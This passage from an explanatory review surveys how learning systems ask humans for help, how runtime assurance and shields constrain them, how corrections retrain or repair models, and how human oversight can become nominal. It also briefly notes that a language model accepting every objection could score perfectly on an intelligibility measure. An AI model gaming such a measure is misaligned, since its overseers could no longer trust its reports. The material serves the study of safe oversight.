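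The computation is also impractical. In the one-dimensional example, for a policy class with a VC dimension of 10, the proof's upper limit on the number of representative policies is about 10⁵⁶, and the agent would have to update the weight of every policy on the list.

### Earning a reward when some states have no way back

The 2024 theorem covers only safety, but a robot also has to deliver its parcels, and its actions affect which situations it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, is never reset, and may enter states it cannot leave.

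They compare two separate runs from the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap on its first step, the agent is charged for the loss at every later step. The proof has three stages:

1. Take a learner that makes few mistakes when it sees the right answer every time, and show it the answer in only a random share of rounds. If the learner would make at most 10 mistakes with full feedback, it makes at most 100 on average when it sees a tenth of the answers.
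2. Add the check for unfamiliar inputs, so that each of those mistakes carries little risk.
3. Prove that any algorithm with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The third stage works because the agent never observes payoffs, so they can't affect its behaviour. The safety limit therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization at once. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into a particular set of states. By the limit, the agent and the mentor have nearly the same chance of being in any such set, good or bad. If the difference is at most 0.01, the agent loses at most about 0.01 units of reward per step by being in worse states, or 10,000 over a million steps. The average loss goes to zero as the difference does.

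Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first guarantee of its kind for an infinite number of states. The new version also improves the query rate, which now shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows how many rounds this factor takes to fall to 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Rounds, 2024 algorithm | Rounds, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
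| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10²² |
| 12,288 (a small colour image) | 10⁴⁹¹⁵⁴ | 10²⁴⁵⁷⁸ |

At a million steps per second, 10²² steps would take over 300 million years. A network can compress an image into far fewer than 12,288 numbers, but even ten dimensions are too many. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting from a set of recorded examples, so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

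### Earlier designs

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and a human advisor. One of the hypotheses must be true, and the number of states must be finite. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent lets the advisor decide.

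The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent can become better than its advisor because it needs the advisor mainly to learn which actions are safe. The limit on the number of delegations grows roughly as the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is about 32 for a million steps. But the limits on delegations and regret both grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the limit on regret becomes meaningful only when the horizon is longer than about a trillion steps, ignoring a constant.

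*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds. The agent considers the most probable ones until they make up a share β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It usually asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than this plan, and it always asks when every plan has a worst case of zero.

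Suppose a harbour robot has never driven off the quay. One possible world matches the real world exactly until the robot drives off the quay, after which every reward is zero. The evidence so far fits this world as well as the real one, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering it, and every plan that takes the robot off the quay has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks for help.

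Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event simple enough to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody has told the agent about that event. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero.

The requirement that the agent be "sufficiently pessimistic" can be severe. If the agent initially assigns one millionth of its belief to the true world and one billionth to the quay world, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999999999%. An agent that considers so many worlds will also avoid many harmless new actions unless the mentor tries them first. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period would reduce the problem by raising the true world's share of the agent's belief. But the results don't show how quickly the queries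 decline, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of worlds.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop rewards, and their agent tries only to act as the human would. It considers several models of the human and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human for help.

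| | Brake | Steer | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Agent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The leftover probability shrinks as the models come to agree, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it goes to zero. They also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the human in control remain unlikely with the agent in control. This requires that the true model of the human be on the list and that the effect of an action not depend on who takes it.

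In a toy test, the agent took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. A client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. There were about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Three steps in eight called for a recommendation, and the agent asked on about 4% of those steps.

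The theorem can't explain this success. If all the models start with equal weight, its guarantee about unlikely events is informative in this example only for probabilities with more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The agent did much better than the theorem guarantees, which is encouraging, but 20 runs of a toy example aren't enough for a user who needs a guarantee.

| Design | What must be on the agent's list | What the human must do | What the agent achieves |
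|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The true environment and advisor | Avoid traps and sometimes take the best action | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and mentor | Never cause the event in question | At least the mentor's reward in the long run, and probably no unprecedented events |
| Cohen and colleagues | The true model of the human | Make the event extremely unlikely | A low probability of the same event |
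| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's policy | Be nearly always safe, with answers that carry over to similar inputs | Nearly the mentor's safety and, in the 2025 version, reward |

All four therefore assume, as KWIK does, that the truth is among the possibilities the learner considers. The 2024 and 2025 algorithms need a reliable measure of similarity instead of a list of possible worlds.

### Learning when to hand over

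Experimenters have mostly given up such proofs and instead train systems to recognise when they need help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides test environments for this problem, with simulated experts. The agent has no contact with the expert during training, and the environment changes before the test. It therefore can't learn from past handovers and has to judge from its own behaviour when to give up control.

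*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second component alongside a robot arm's controller. This component decides when to intervene, whether to use a written program or a correction to the arm's path, and when to return control. A person can override everything with a hand-held controller. The evaluation counts the steps under human control and the successes in three runs of 20 episodes per task. Even 60 successes out of 60 would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%, so a test of this size can show whether a robot has learned a task but can't rule out a rare catastrophe.

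A human override is also a weaker safeguard than a request for help. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. A mentor who is asked for help only has to choose a safe action, while one who watches in order to override has to spot the danger in the agent's actions.

In *EqC* (2026), the expert that takes over is a program. A robot folds clothes until a monitor raises a persistent alarm. The robot then stops, and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes folding from that point. The recording becomes a new training example. Before the test, the agent had studied human demonstrations and practised on the real robot. Using an agent removes the wait for a person, but the outcome depends on another learned component that nobody has proved correct.

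### What the system does while it waits

A system folding a shirt can pause while it waits for help, but most systems that move can't simply stop where they are, and waiting may itself have effects that cannot be undone. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres per second, so if a remote operator takes ten seconds to reply, the car will have gone almost 140 metres. The theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the mentor's answer arrives before the situation changes.

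The water tank must stay between 10 and 100 litres while the system waits for help, with an inflow of 5 litres a minute when the valve is open and a draw of up to 3. If a learned controller sends a query at 20 litres and leaves the valve shut, the tank could reach its lower limit after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. With the valve open, it couldn't reach the upper limit for 16 minutes. At 90 litres, the tank could reach its upper limit after 2 minutes with the valve open, but would be safe for more than 26 with it shut. No fixed valve position is safe for long at every level, so the system needs another controller to run the tank until the reply arrives.

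### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. A learned controller normally operates the system, but a simple controller proved safe takes over when a limit is near. In the tank, the backup can be the original 50-litre rule, whose proof covers every starting level within the limits.

The switch must happen while the backup can still prevent a violation. If the controllers read the level once a minute, the level can rise by up to 5 litres or fall by up to 3 before the next reading, so the backup must take over above 95 litres and below 13. Between those levels, the learned controller can do anything, even act at random, and the tank will neither overflow nor run dry, so nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller. Even the one that opened the valve below 98 litres would be safe with this backup, because it would lose control above 95, before it could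 cause an overflow.

Such a backup also solves the problem of waiting, because it can run the tank indefinitely, whether the human takes a minute or a week to reply. For a car, the backup might slow down and stop at the roadside, but stopping isn't safe if the warning comes when the car is already on a railway crossing. The monitor has to warn while the backup can still act safely.

### Shielding

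A shield is a verified filter that checks each proposed action and blocks the unsafe ones. Suppose the tank's valve has settings from 0 to 5 litres a minute. At 97 litres, the shield blocks settings 4 and 5, because the level would exceed 100 if nobody drew any water. The learned controller can still choose any setting from 0 to 3, whereas the backup in runtime assurance would shut the valve completely. Shielding therefore interferes less, but it has to assess every action separately.

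Looking one step ahead isn't always enough. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. A filter that blocks only actions that would take the car over the stop line within the next tenth of a second would intervene too late for the car to stop before the line. A correct shield allows an action only if a safe action will still be available at every later step. Proving this requires a model of how the system moves.

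A filter can also be learned. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), an AI agent narrows the available actions to a smaller set, and a person chooses from that set. In a study of 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game, those with this support did about 30% better than people who played alone and more than 2% better than the AI agent. The filter improved average results, but there was no proof that the remaining actions were safe.

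### When there is no specification to enforce

Runtime assurance and shielding require a definition of what counts as unsafe. Plaut and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that earlier work without a mentor often gives the agent the exact safety constraint or a policy already known to be safe. Both are available for the tank, whose limits are numbers and whose level a sensor measures directly.

A shield for a car can enforce "never go too fast to stop before an obstacle", provided that the sensors detect the obstacle. It can't enforce "obey every traffic sign" in the same way, because it relies on the classifier to identify each sign. If the classifier labels the delivery-robot sign "no entry", the shield will apply the no-entry rule without error, even though it is the wrong rule for that sign.

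Kosoy distinguishes two ways of giving a machine what people know about danger. Engineers can write it down as a mathematical specification, or the machine can learn it from a person while it works. Kosoy finds the second attractive because human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise. A car could use both, with the shield enforcing physical limits such as speed and distance, and a person interpreting the unknown sign. If the shield and its backup keep the car safe until the person replies, the monitor only has to detect that the sign is unfamiliar, not judge how dangerous it is.

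## How corrections change the system, and what they can break

A person's answer about an unfamiliar sign settles only that case. The system has to change to get the next one right without asking, and a change that fixes one case can cause errors in others. The risk depends on whether the person provides a label, an action, an edit to stored examples or an amended explanation.

### A new label, followed by retraining

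In the simplest case, the human labels the flagged image "robot lane", an engineer adds it to the training data, and training adjusts the network's weights until the answer is right. But all the classes share those weights, so the adjustment can destroy what the network learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Correcting one error can cause another, even in a classifier with only two weights. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of an image's two features by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "no entry" and a negative one means "robot lane". With weights of 1 and −1, an ordinary no-entry sign with features (2, 1) has a total of 1, which is correct, but a robot-lane sign with features (3, 1) has a total of 2, which is wrong. Training on the robot-lane sign alone lowers the weights in proportion to its features, for instance by 0.75 and 0.25.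 The robot-lane sign's total then becomes −0.5, which is correct, but the no-entry sign's total falls to −0.75, so the classifier now labels it "robot lane".

| Weights | Total for the no-entry sign | Total for the robot-lane sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 (before the correction) | 1 | 2 (wrong) |
| 0.25 and −1.25 (trained on the new sign) | −0.75 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| −1 and 2.5 (trained on both signs) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

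The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Active monitoring does this when it retrains. Replay helps preserve the network's answers on the old examples it includes, but there is no proof that it preserves any others, so engineers have to test the new network on old images kept out of training. A version-space learner can't forget in this way because each label permanently rules out some hypotheses, whereas a network keeps only one set of weights and no record of what earlier labels ruled out.

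### Training on flagged inputs only

Retraining can also go wrong because the human labels only the images that the monitor flags. Suppose 1,000 no-entry signs and 50 robot-lane signs pass the camera, and the monitor flags 60 no-entry signs and 40 robot-lane signs. Robot-lane signs then make up 40% of the new labels but less than 5% of the signs on the road. A network trained on these labels will tend to classify too many doubtful signs as robot-lane signs. The 60 no-entry signs are also unrepresentative, because the monitor probably flagged them for being dirty, bent or badly lit.

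An engineer can correct this selection bias by adding random spot checks like those of Vishwakarma and colleagues and weighting each checked image by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Without spot checks, weighting cannot correct the bias, because the unflagged images had no chance of selection.

The corrected sample is more clearly useful for measuring errors than for training. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a mathematical review of learning from corrections, cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which removing the selection bias did not necessarily improve the training of deep networks.

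### A corrected action

A controller can learn by imitation if it is trained to predict an expert's action in each recorded situation. The recordings contain only situations that the expert gets into. A driving controller that drifts to the edge of the road may therefore have no example of how to get back, so one mistake makes another more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner errs at a rate ε in situations the expert visits. The learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

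T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the limit is 100, which no run of 100 steps can exceed anyway. If every step after the learner's first mistake is also wrong, about 37 of the 100 steps are wrong on average.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner do the task and record the situations it gets into.
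3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new learner on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the learner that performs best in a final test.

The expert now supplies corrections for the learner's own mistakes, and because step 4 keeps the old data, it also acts as replay. The extra cost is at most

uTε + a constant.

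Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the main term in the example is 1 instead of 100.

That comparison uses the same value of ε in both formulas, but ε measures something different in each. In the second, ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations that the learners got into, including the edge of the road. This wider range may be harder to learn. A controller that errs in 1% of the expert's situations might err in 5% of the learners' situations, which would raise the main term to 5.

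The advantage disappears if mistakes are irreversible. If a delivery robot drives off a quay, for example, no expert can recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound again grows with T². The guarantee also covers only the finished controller. DAgger has to let unfinished learners act and make mistakes to collect its data, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to u times T.

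Ross and colleagues could allow that because they tested the method in video games. In one, a controller learned to steer a kart around a track floating in space, where it could fall off at any point. A human supplied the correct steering. With plain imitation, performance did not improve as the controller trained on more laps, because nearly all the laps looked alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, which used about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

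In the other game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The plain imitator often got stuck right in front of one, because its training data had no examples of jumping from there. DAgger's controllers learned to get unstuck. The best one covered an average distance of 3,030 per stage, out of about 4,250, so it still failed to finish many stages.

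### The case for plain imitation

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that theory has exaggerated the gap between the two methods. The older analysis starts from an error rate per step, whereas they ask how many complete demonstrations a learner needs. They train the learner with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action.

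If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and one of N candidate policies matches the expert exactly, the extra cost after n demonstrations is at most about

T × ln(N) / n.

The older bound has T² in place of T. With 1,000 candidates and 690 demonstrations of 100 steps each, it is about 100 and the new one is about 1, ignoring constants. The improvement requires the same rule to apply at every step, so that a longer demonstration provides more evidence about that rule. This offsets the longer time in which a mistake can do damage.

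Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert during the task cannot do better than this without further assumptions about the policies, even in tasks where recovery is easy. They trained imitators to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game. After they scaled the rewards to make tasks of different lengths comparable, the imitators' loss relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the task.

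This is consistent with the kart experiment. The kart's controller was a weighted sum of pixel values, which probably could not match a human's steering exactly. If so, the assumption that the true policy is among the candidates failed. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive corrections to help in practice, for reasons that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture. The quadratic growth can also return if the expert sometimes chooses at random.

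### Learning from people who take over a robot

In DAgger, an expert names the right action while the learner stays in control, but people who supervise robots more often take the controls themselves. *HIL-UMI* (2026) describes two recent systems that learn from such interventions. HIL-SERL combines interventions with reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from rewards. RECAP trains on demonstrations, the robot's own experience and corrections by a remote operator. Both need a real robot and someone to supervise it, which limits how much data a laboratory can collect.

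The proof for DAgger takes the expert's action as the standard, but a person who grabs the controls when a cup is already tipping may not act as they would have with time to prepare. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that real interventions in robot manipulation were often suboptimal and could diverge from what the robot was learning to do. *ROVE* (2026) reports a similar problem with humanoid robots, whose many joints are hard to control remotely. A robot that simply imitates its operator can pick up the operator's hesitation and mistakes.

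Newer methods therefore treat a correction as evidence rather than as an action to copy. *ROVE* learns from data of mixed quality to estimate how good each situation is, then uses the estimates to improve the robot's policy. *BEE* (2026) handles each direction of movement separately. It predicts how a person would correct a proposed action and how much such corrections vary. The robot has to stay close to the human's corrections in directions where they are consistent, and may depart from them where they vary.

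For example, people closing a lid might all move it to the same place but at different speeds. *BEE* weights each direction by 1 divided by the variance of the corrections in that direction. If the typical spread is 1 millimetre sideways and 10 millimetres along the path, the sideways constraint is 100 times as strong. This works well for random variation, but if every operator makes the same mistake, the corrections are consistent, so the constraint holds the robot to the mistake.

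*Q-OIL* and *ROVE* both report better results than earlier methods on real robots. These results are experimental, and neither paper offers a bound like DAgger's.

### Editing a memory without retraining

Some systems store their knowledge as a list of examples, which a person can edit directly. Abbas and colleagues tested this on PatchCore, a program that looks for defects in photographs of factory products. PatchCore divides a photograph into 784 overlapping patches and compares each with a memory bank of patches from good products. A patch's score is its average distance from the nine nearest stored patches. The photograph takes the score of its highest-scoring patch, and a high score raises an alarm.

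If a quality inspector says that a flagged product is normal, the method adds the product's patches to the bank. Similar products then get lower scores immediately, without retraining the network that describes the patches. A review takes about a minute.

The method worked best when the bank was small. Abbas and colleagues built banks from only ten photographs for each of 15 kinds of product or surface, simulated an inspector's corrections, and measured AUROC on photographs not used in the corrections. Scores improved significantly for 12 kinds and fell significantly for none. Corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap between the small bank and an uncorrected bank built from all the training photographs. For metal nuts, the score rose from 67.7 to 92.7 after about 42 reviews, above the full bank's 90.0. For screws, it rose from 46.7 to 67.1 after 90 reviews, still far below the full bank's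 87.0.

The same corrections sometimes did harm when applied to full banks. Most of the new patches duplicated ones already stored, and adding them changed decisions that had been right. The researchers therefore tried a filter that adds a patch only if it is farther from the bank than the median patch of a normal product.

| Product | Before | All patches added | Only novel patches added |
|---|---|---|---|
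| Toothbrush | 82.6 | 97.2 | 92.7 |
| Metal nut | 90.0 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| Pill | 92.8 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| Transistor | 96.2 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| Grid | 86.6 | 81.9 | 83.5 |

With the filter, the grid texture was the only one of the 15 to get significantly worse. An inspector would not have noticed the harm, because the score on the reviewed photographs rose even where performance on new ones fell. The bank contained patches from the reviewed photographs, so the detector was partly being tested on examples it had memorised. To find out whether corrections help, an engineer needs a set of photographs that nobody ever corrects.

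The method also corrects false alarms but not missed defects. For a missed defect, it removes the five stored patches nearest to the defective photograph's most isolated patch, which did not help on toothbrushes. When the researchers instead removed the stored patches nearest to the patch that had set the photograph's score, AUROC fell from about 81 to about 55 in a single test run, because the stored patches near a missed defect also prevent false alarms on normal products. Adding a second bank of known defects lowered AUROC by 22.6 points on pills and 29.9 on screws.

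Corrections work when they make the detector accept more, so the inspector can correct false alarms but has no effective way to teach the system about a defect it missed. At a fixed threshold, adding patches can only lower scores, much as false alarms in active monitoring can only raise thresholds. PatchCore's threshold also moves, however, because the method recalculates it after each correction.

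The simulated inspector was always right, so the simulation did not test the effect of wrong labels. A bank built from ten photographs holds only 78 patches, and one defective product labelled "normal" could add as many as ten times that number.

### Repairing a network with a proof

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduced a way to correct an ordinary network, which has no list of examples to edit, by changing its weights. A person supplies a set of inputs with the right answers, and the algorithm finds the smallest change to one layer that is guaranteed to make the network give all of those answers. If no change to that layer would work, the algorithm proves it.

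The last layer is the easiest to repair. For a given image, the values entering that layer are fixed and each score is a weighted sum of them, so requiring one label to score higher than another gives a linear inequality in the weights. Standard optimisation software can find the smallest change that satisfies a list of such inequalities. Changing a weight in an earlier layer may switch later neurons on or off, and the scores are then no longer linear in the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping a copy of the network with the original weights, which determines which neurons are on, and changing only a second copy that computes the values.

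Suppose a repair to the two-weight classifier must bring the total for the robot-lane sign, with features (3, 1), down to −0.5. The smallest change lowers the first weight from 1 to 0.17 and leaves the second at −1. The guarantee covers the fix to the robot-lane sign but not the effect on the no-entry sign, whose total falls from 1 to −0.67. The repair therefore causes the same damage as retraining did.

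The engineer can add the no-entry sign to the list and require a total of at least 0.5. The smallest repair then gives weights of −1 and 2.5, which label both signs correctly. But it changes the weights by 5.5 in total instead of 0.83, and it now mislabels a third sign, another no-entry sign with the features (2, 0.5), whose total falls from 1.5 to −0.75.

If the engineer adds the third sign too, no repair exists. The robot-lane sign's features equal those of the third sign plus half those of the first, so its total must be positive whenever both of their totals are. The engineer then has to try another layer or a larger network.

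Sotoudeh and Thakur call the accuracy lost on other inputs "drawdown", which they can measure only by testing. If the network's neurons compute piecewise-linear functions, their method can also guarantee the answers for infinitely many inputs at once, such as all the images between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a second copy of the network, so the repaired network keeps the original's structure. Both methods prove the answers only for the listed inputs, so confirming one photograph of a sign guarantees the answer for that photograph alone.

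### A corrected explanation

A label or an action does not explain why the system's answer was wrong. When a person straightens a mug that a robot is about to put down at an angle, the correction might be about the angle, the speed or the place. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), the person also describes the correction in words. A model that processes images and text then generates explanations that fit both the movement and the description, producing a rule such as "while placing the mug, avoid tilting it". Because the rule applies only during that part of the task, it interferes less with the robot's other behaviour than changing the whole policy would. The paper reports that such rules carried over to new scenes and object positions without further training.

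*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) defines a protocol in which a human and a machine take turns sending a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The tag depends on how the other side's last prediction and explanation compare with the sender's own.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
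| Predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

REVISE means that the sender has changed its own answer, and REFUTE means that it has not.

One example is a program that checks chest X-rays for Covid-19. Neural networks estimate the probability of several features, and a decision tree uses them to reach a diagnosis, so the path through the tree serves as the explanation. For one X-ray, the program predicted "not Covid" and gave five reasons, including a low probability of air-space opacification (cloudy areas in the lung) and a high probability of an enlarged heart. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid.

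The radiologist seems to dispute both the prediction and the explanation, so under a strict reading of the table the reply should be tagged REJECT. Baskar and colleagues treat it as a refutation. Later software for the protocol would also tag it REFUTE, because the software allows REJECT only after a minimum number of messages.

Suppose the program then learns from the radiologist's reply and sends "Covid, because of the cloudy area in the upper right lung", tagged REVISE. The radiologist agrees with both the diagnosis and the explanation and sends RATIFY. The program compares this message with its new answer and also sends RATIFY, which ends the session. The radiologist's earlier reply was more useful than the label "Covid" would have been, because it indicated that the error came from the network that estimates cloudy areas, not from the decision tree.

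An exchange is one-way intelligible for a participant who sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both participants. Baskar and colleagues identify conditions under which a session must end and under which the protocol correctly implements their rules for inferring that one side has understood the other. They do not prove that the agreed diagnosis is right, or that the revised program still reads earlier X-rays correctly.

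### Experiments with a language model

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the protocol with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One task was to diagnose 20 X-rays. A database of expert reports took the human's place, and a second language model judged whether two explanations agreed. The other task was to propose ways to synthesise 20 drug molecules. A chemist among the researchers assessed the proposals in one test, and two other chemists assessed proposals in less controlled tests. Each session was limited to ten messages.

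| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays | Molecules, controlled test | Molecules, chemist 1 | Molecules, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Both sides ratified immediately | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Machine revised and never refuted or rejected | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Human revised and never refuted or rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A session can count as two-way intelligible without the two sides agreeing. In the controlled molecule test, 18 sessions counted as two-way intelligible, but the two sides agreed in only 15, almost immediately in 8 and after some argument in 7.

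The last two rows also raise a doubt about the measure. A language model that accepted every objection, right or wrong, would send only RATIFY and REVISE, and so would score perfectly on intelligibility. In the controlled tests, Mestha and colleagues guarded against this by letting the model revise only if the revision improved its accuracy on separate examples, and its performance rose as sessions got longer. The tests with the two outside chemists had no such check, so the human's replies could count as intelligible to the model under the protocol's definition without the model performing any better.

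These corrections also don't last by themselves. The replies are added to the model's input text but don't change its weights, so they can't erase earlier knowledge. The published algorithm starts each new case with an empty record, so a correction doesn't carry over to the next X-ray.

### People choose what to correct

The theorems about queries assume that the system picks a case and the human answers it. But in many tools, the human looks at a result and decides what to correct. Sporring examines this kind of correction in image segmentation, where software labels every pixel, for example as tumour or healthy tissue, and a person paints over the mistakes.

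An unmarked pixel may be correct, or it may be an error that the person overlooked or saw but did not fix. Suppose an image of 10,000 pixels contains 400 errors, and the person notices 240 of them and marks 120. If the software treats the other 9,880 pixels as confirmed, it trains on 280 wrong labels. Weighting by the chance of selection would require knowing how likely the person was to notice and mark each error, and a log of displayed images and brush strokes does not contain that information.

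*Q-OIL* found that people intervene when a robot's progress stalls. A robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong shelf might therefore receive no correction for some time, and a learner that treats silence as approval would learn that the movement was correct.

A person's choice of examples can itself be informative, since a good teacher picks ones that clear up a misunderstanding. Some learning methods use a model of how teachers choose, but Sporring warns that the benefit can disappear if real teachers choose differently from the model.

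Sporring also separates how much a correction tells the system from how much the system improves. Let a system's excess error be the amount by which its predictions are worse than the best possible ones given the same data. Then, on average,

improvement = information in the correction + excess error before − excess error after.

All of these quantities are in bits, and the information counts only if it concerns labels on which the system will be judged. If a correction carries 0.5 bits but the update raises the excess error by 0.6 bits, from 0.1 to 0.7, the system gets worse by 0.1 bits. Forgetting and redundant patches can have this effect.

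In one of Sporring's examples, four pixels are equally important, and the system assigns their correct labels probabilities of 1, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2. The error at each pixel is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, so the average error is (0 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.25 bits. The person has time to mark two pixels, and the update fixes only those.

| Pixels marked | New labels learned | Average error afterwards |
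|---|---|---|
| Third and fourth | 2 | 0.75 |
| First and second | 1 | 0.5 |

The second choice wastes a mark on a pixel the system already labels correctly, but it removes the most serious mistake. Selecting only pixels where the system has low confidence would lead to the first choice and leave the high-confidence error uncorrected.

### The cost of a correction

Researchers often measure human effort by the number of clicks or labels, but these counts can be poor measures of time. In an annotation study that Sporring describes, annotators took about four seconds to decide that an image needed no clicks, and rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three. Later rounds took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. Tests with simulated users also underestimate how many clicks a method needs. When researchers replaced the usual simulated clicks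 with ones modelled on 475,544 real clicks, segmentation tools needed about 5% to 29% more clicks to reach the same quality.

The quality of the corrected image does not reliably indicate what the system has learned. Five people used two tools to outline organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues, in microscope images. Both tools took 0.7 seconds per object. CellPose produced better outlines during the session, scoring 0.76 against 0.72, but the other tool did better on new images afterwards, scoring 0.51 against 0.42.

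Time savings measured late in a project can also be misleading. A physician who corrected a system's outlines of 933 hearts took an average of 122 seconds for each of the last ten, compared with 421 seconds to outline a heart by hand. That comparison leaves out the earlier hearts, which the physician corrected while the system was still learning.

A fairer test gives corrections and ordinary labelling the same amount of time. Two annotators ran this comparison on three sets of images with RootPainter, a program that trains a network while a person corrects it. Measurements based on the network's output explained 80% of the variation in the true values after corrections and 75% after ordinary labelling. The difference was not statistically significant.

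## What real people do when they are the authority

Most of the theorems about feedback assume the person who answers is right, attentive and available. Active monitoring, for example, treats every human label as correct and adds it to its training data. In some settings, real supervisors miss most errors, partly because of how a system requests their attention.

### What the human can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes human supervision using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve. It models the supervised system as an oracle machine, a program that can query an outside source (the oracle) when it can't work out the answer itself. The human is the oracle, and developers write the program without knowing what the human will answer.

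| Arrangement | What the human does | Counterpart in computability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Watches, and at most stops the system | A total function, which the program computes alone for every input |
| Endpoint action | Gives one answer after the program has finished, which settles the result | A many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | Answers several questions, and the program uses each answer in its next step | A Turing reduction |

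A Turing reduction can do more than a many-one reduction, even with the same oracle. Suppose an oracle reports whether any given program will eventually stop. A second program can identify programs that run forever by querying the oracle and reversing its answer. A many-one reduction doesn't allow this, because it must use the oracle's answer unchanged, and no rephrasing of the question will produce the reversed answer in every case. Similarly, a program that hands over to a human at the endpoint can't ask a follow-up question or check the reply against other evidence.

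The model classifies how much influence a person has, not how well they use it, because it doesn't assume that the person is right or consistent. The same person may answer differently when tired, and Chiodo and colleagues cite research in which radiologists judged prostate images more pessimistically later in the day.

A person can also have less influence in practice than their formal role gives them. If someone approves every output, the system does exactly what it would have done alone, so an endpoint action has become trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues cite the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A human nominally acted on its automated scores, but the courts treated the arrangement as trivial monitoring.

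### Five places where supervision fails

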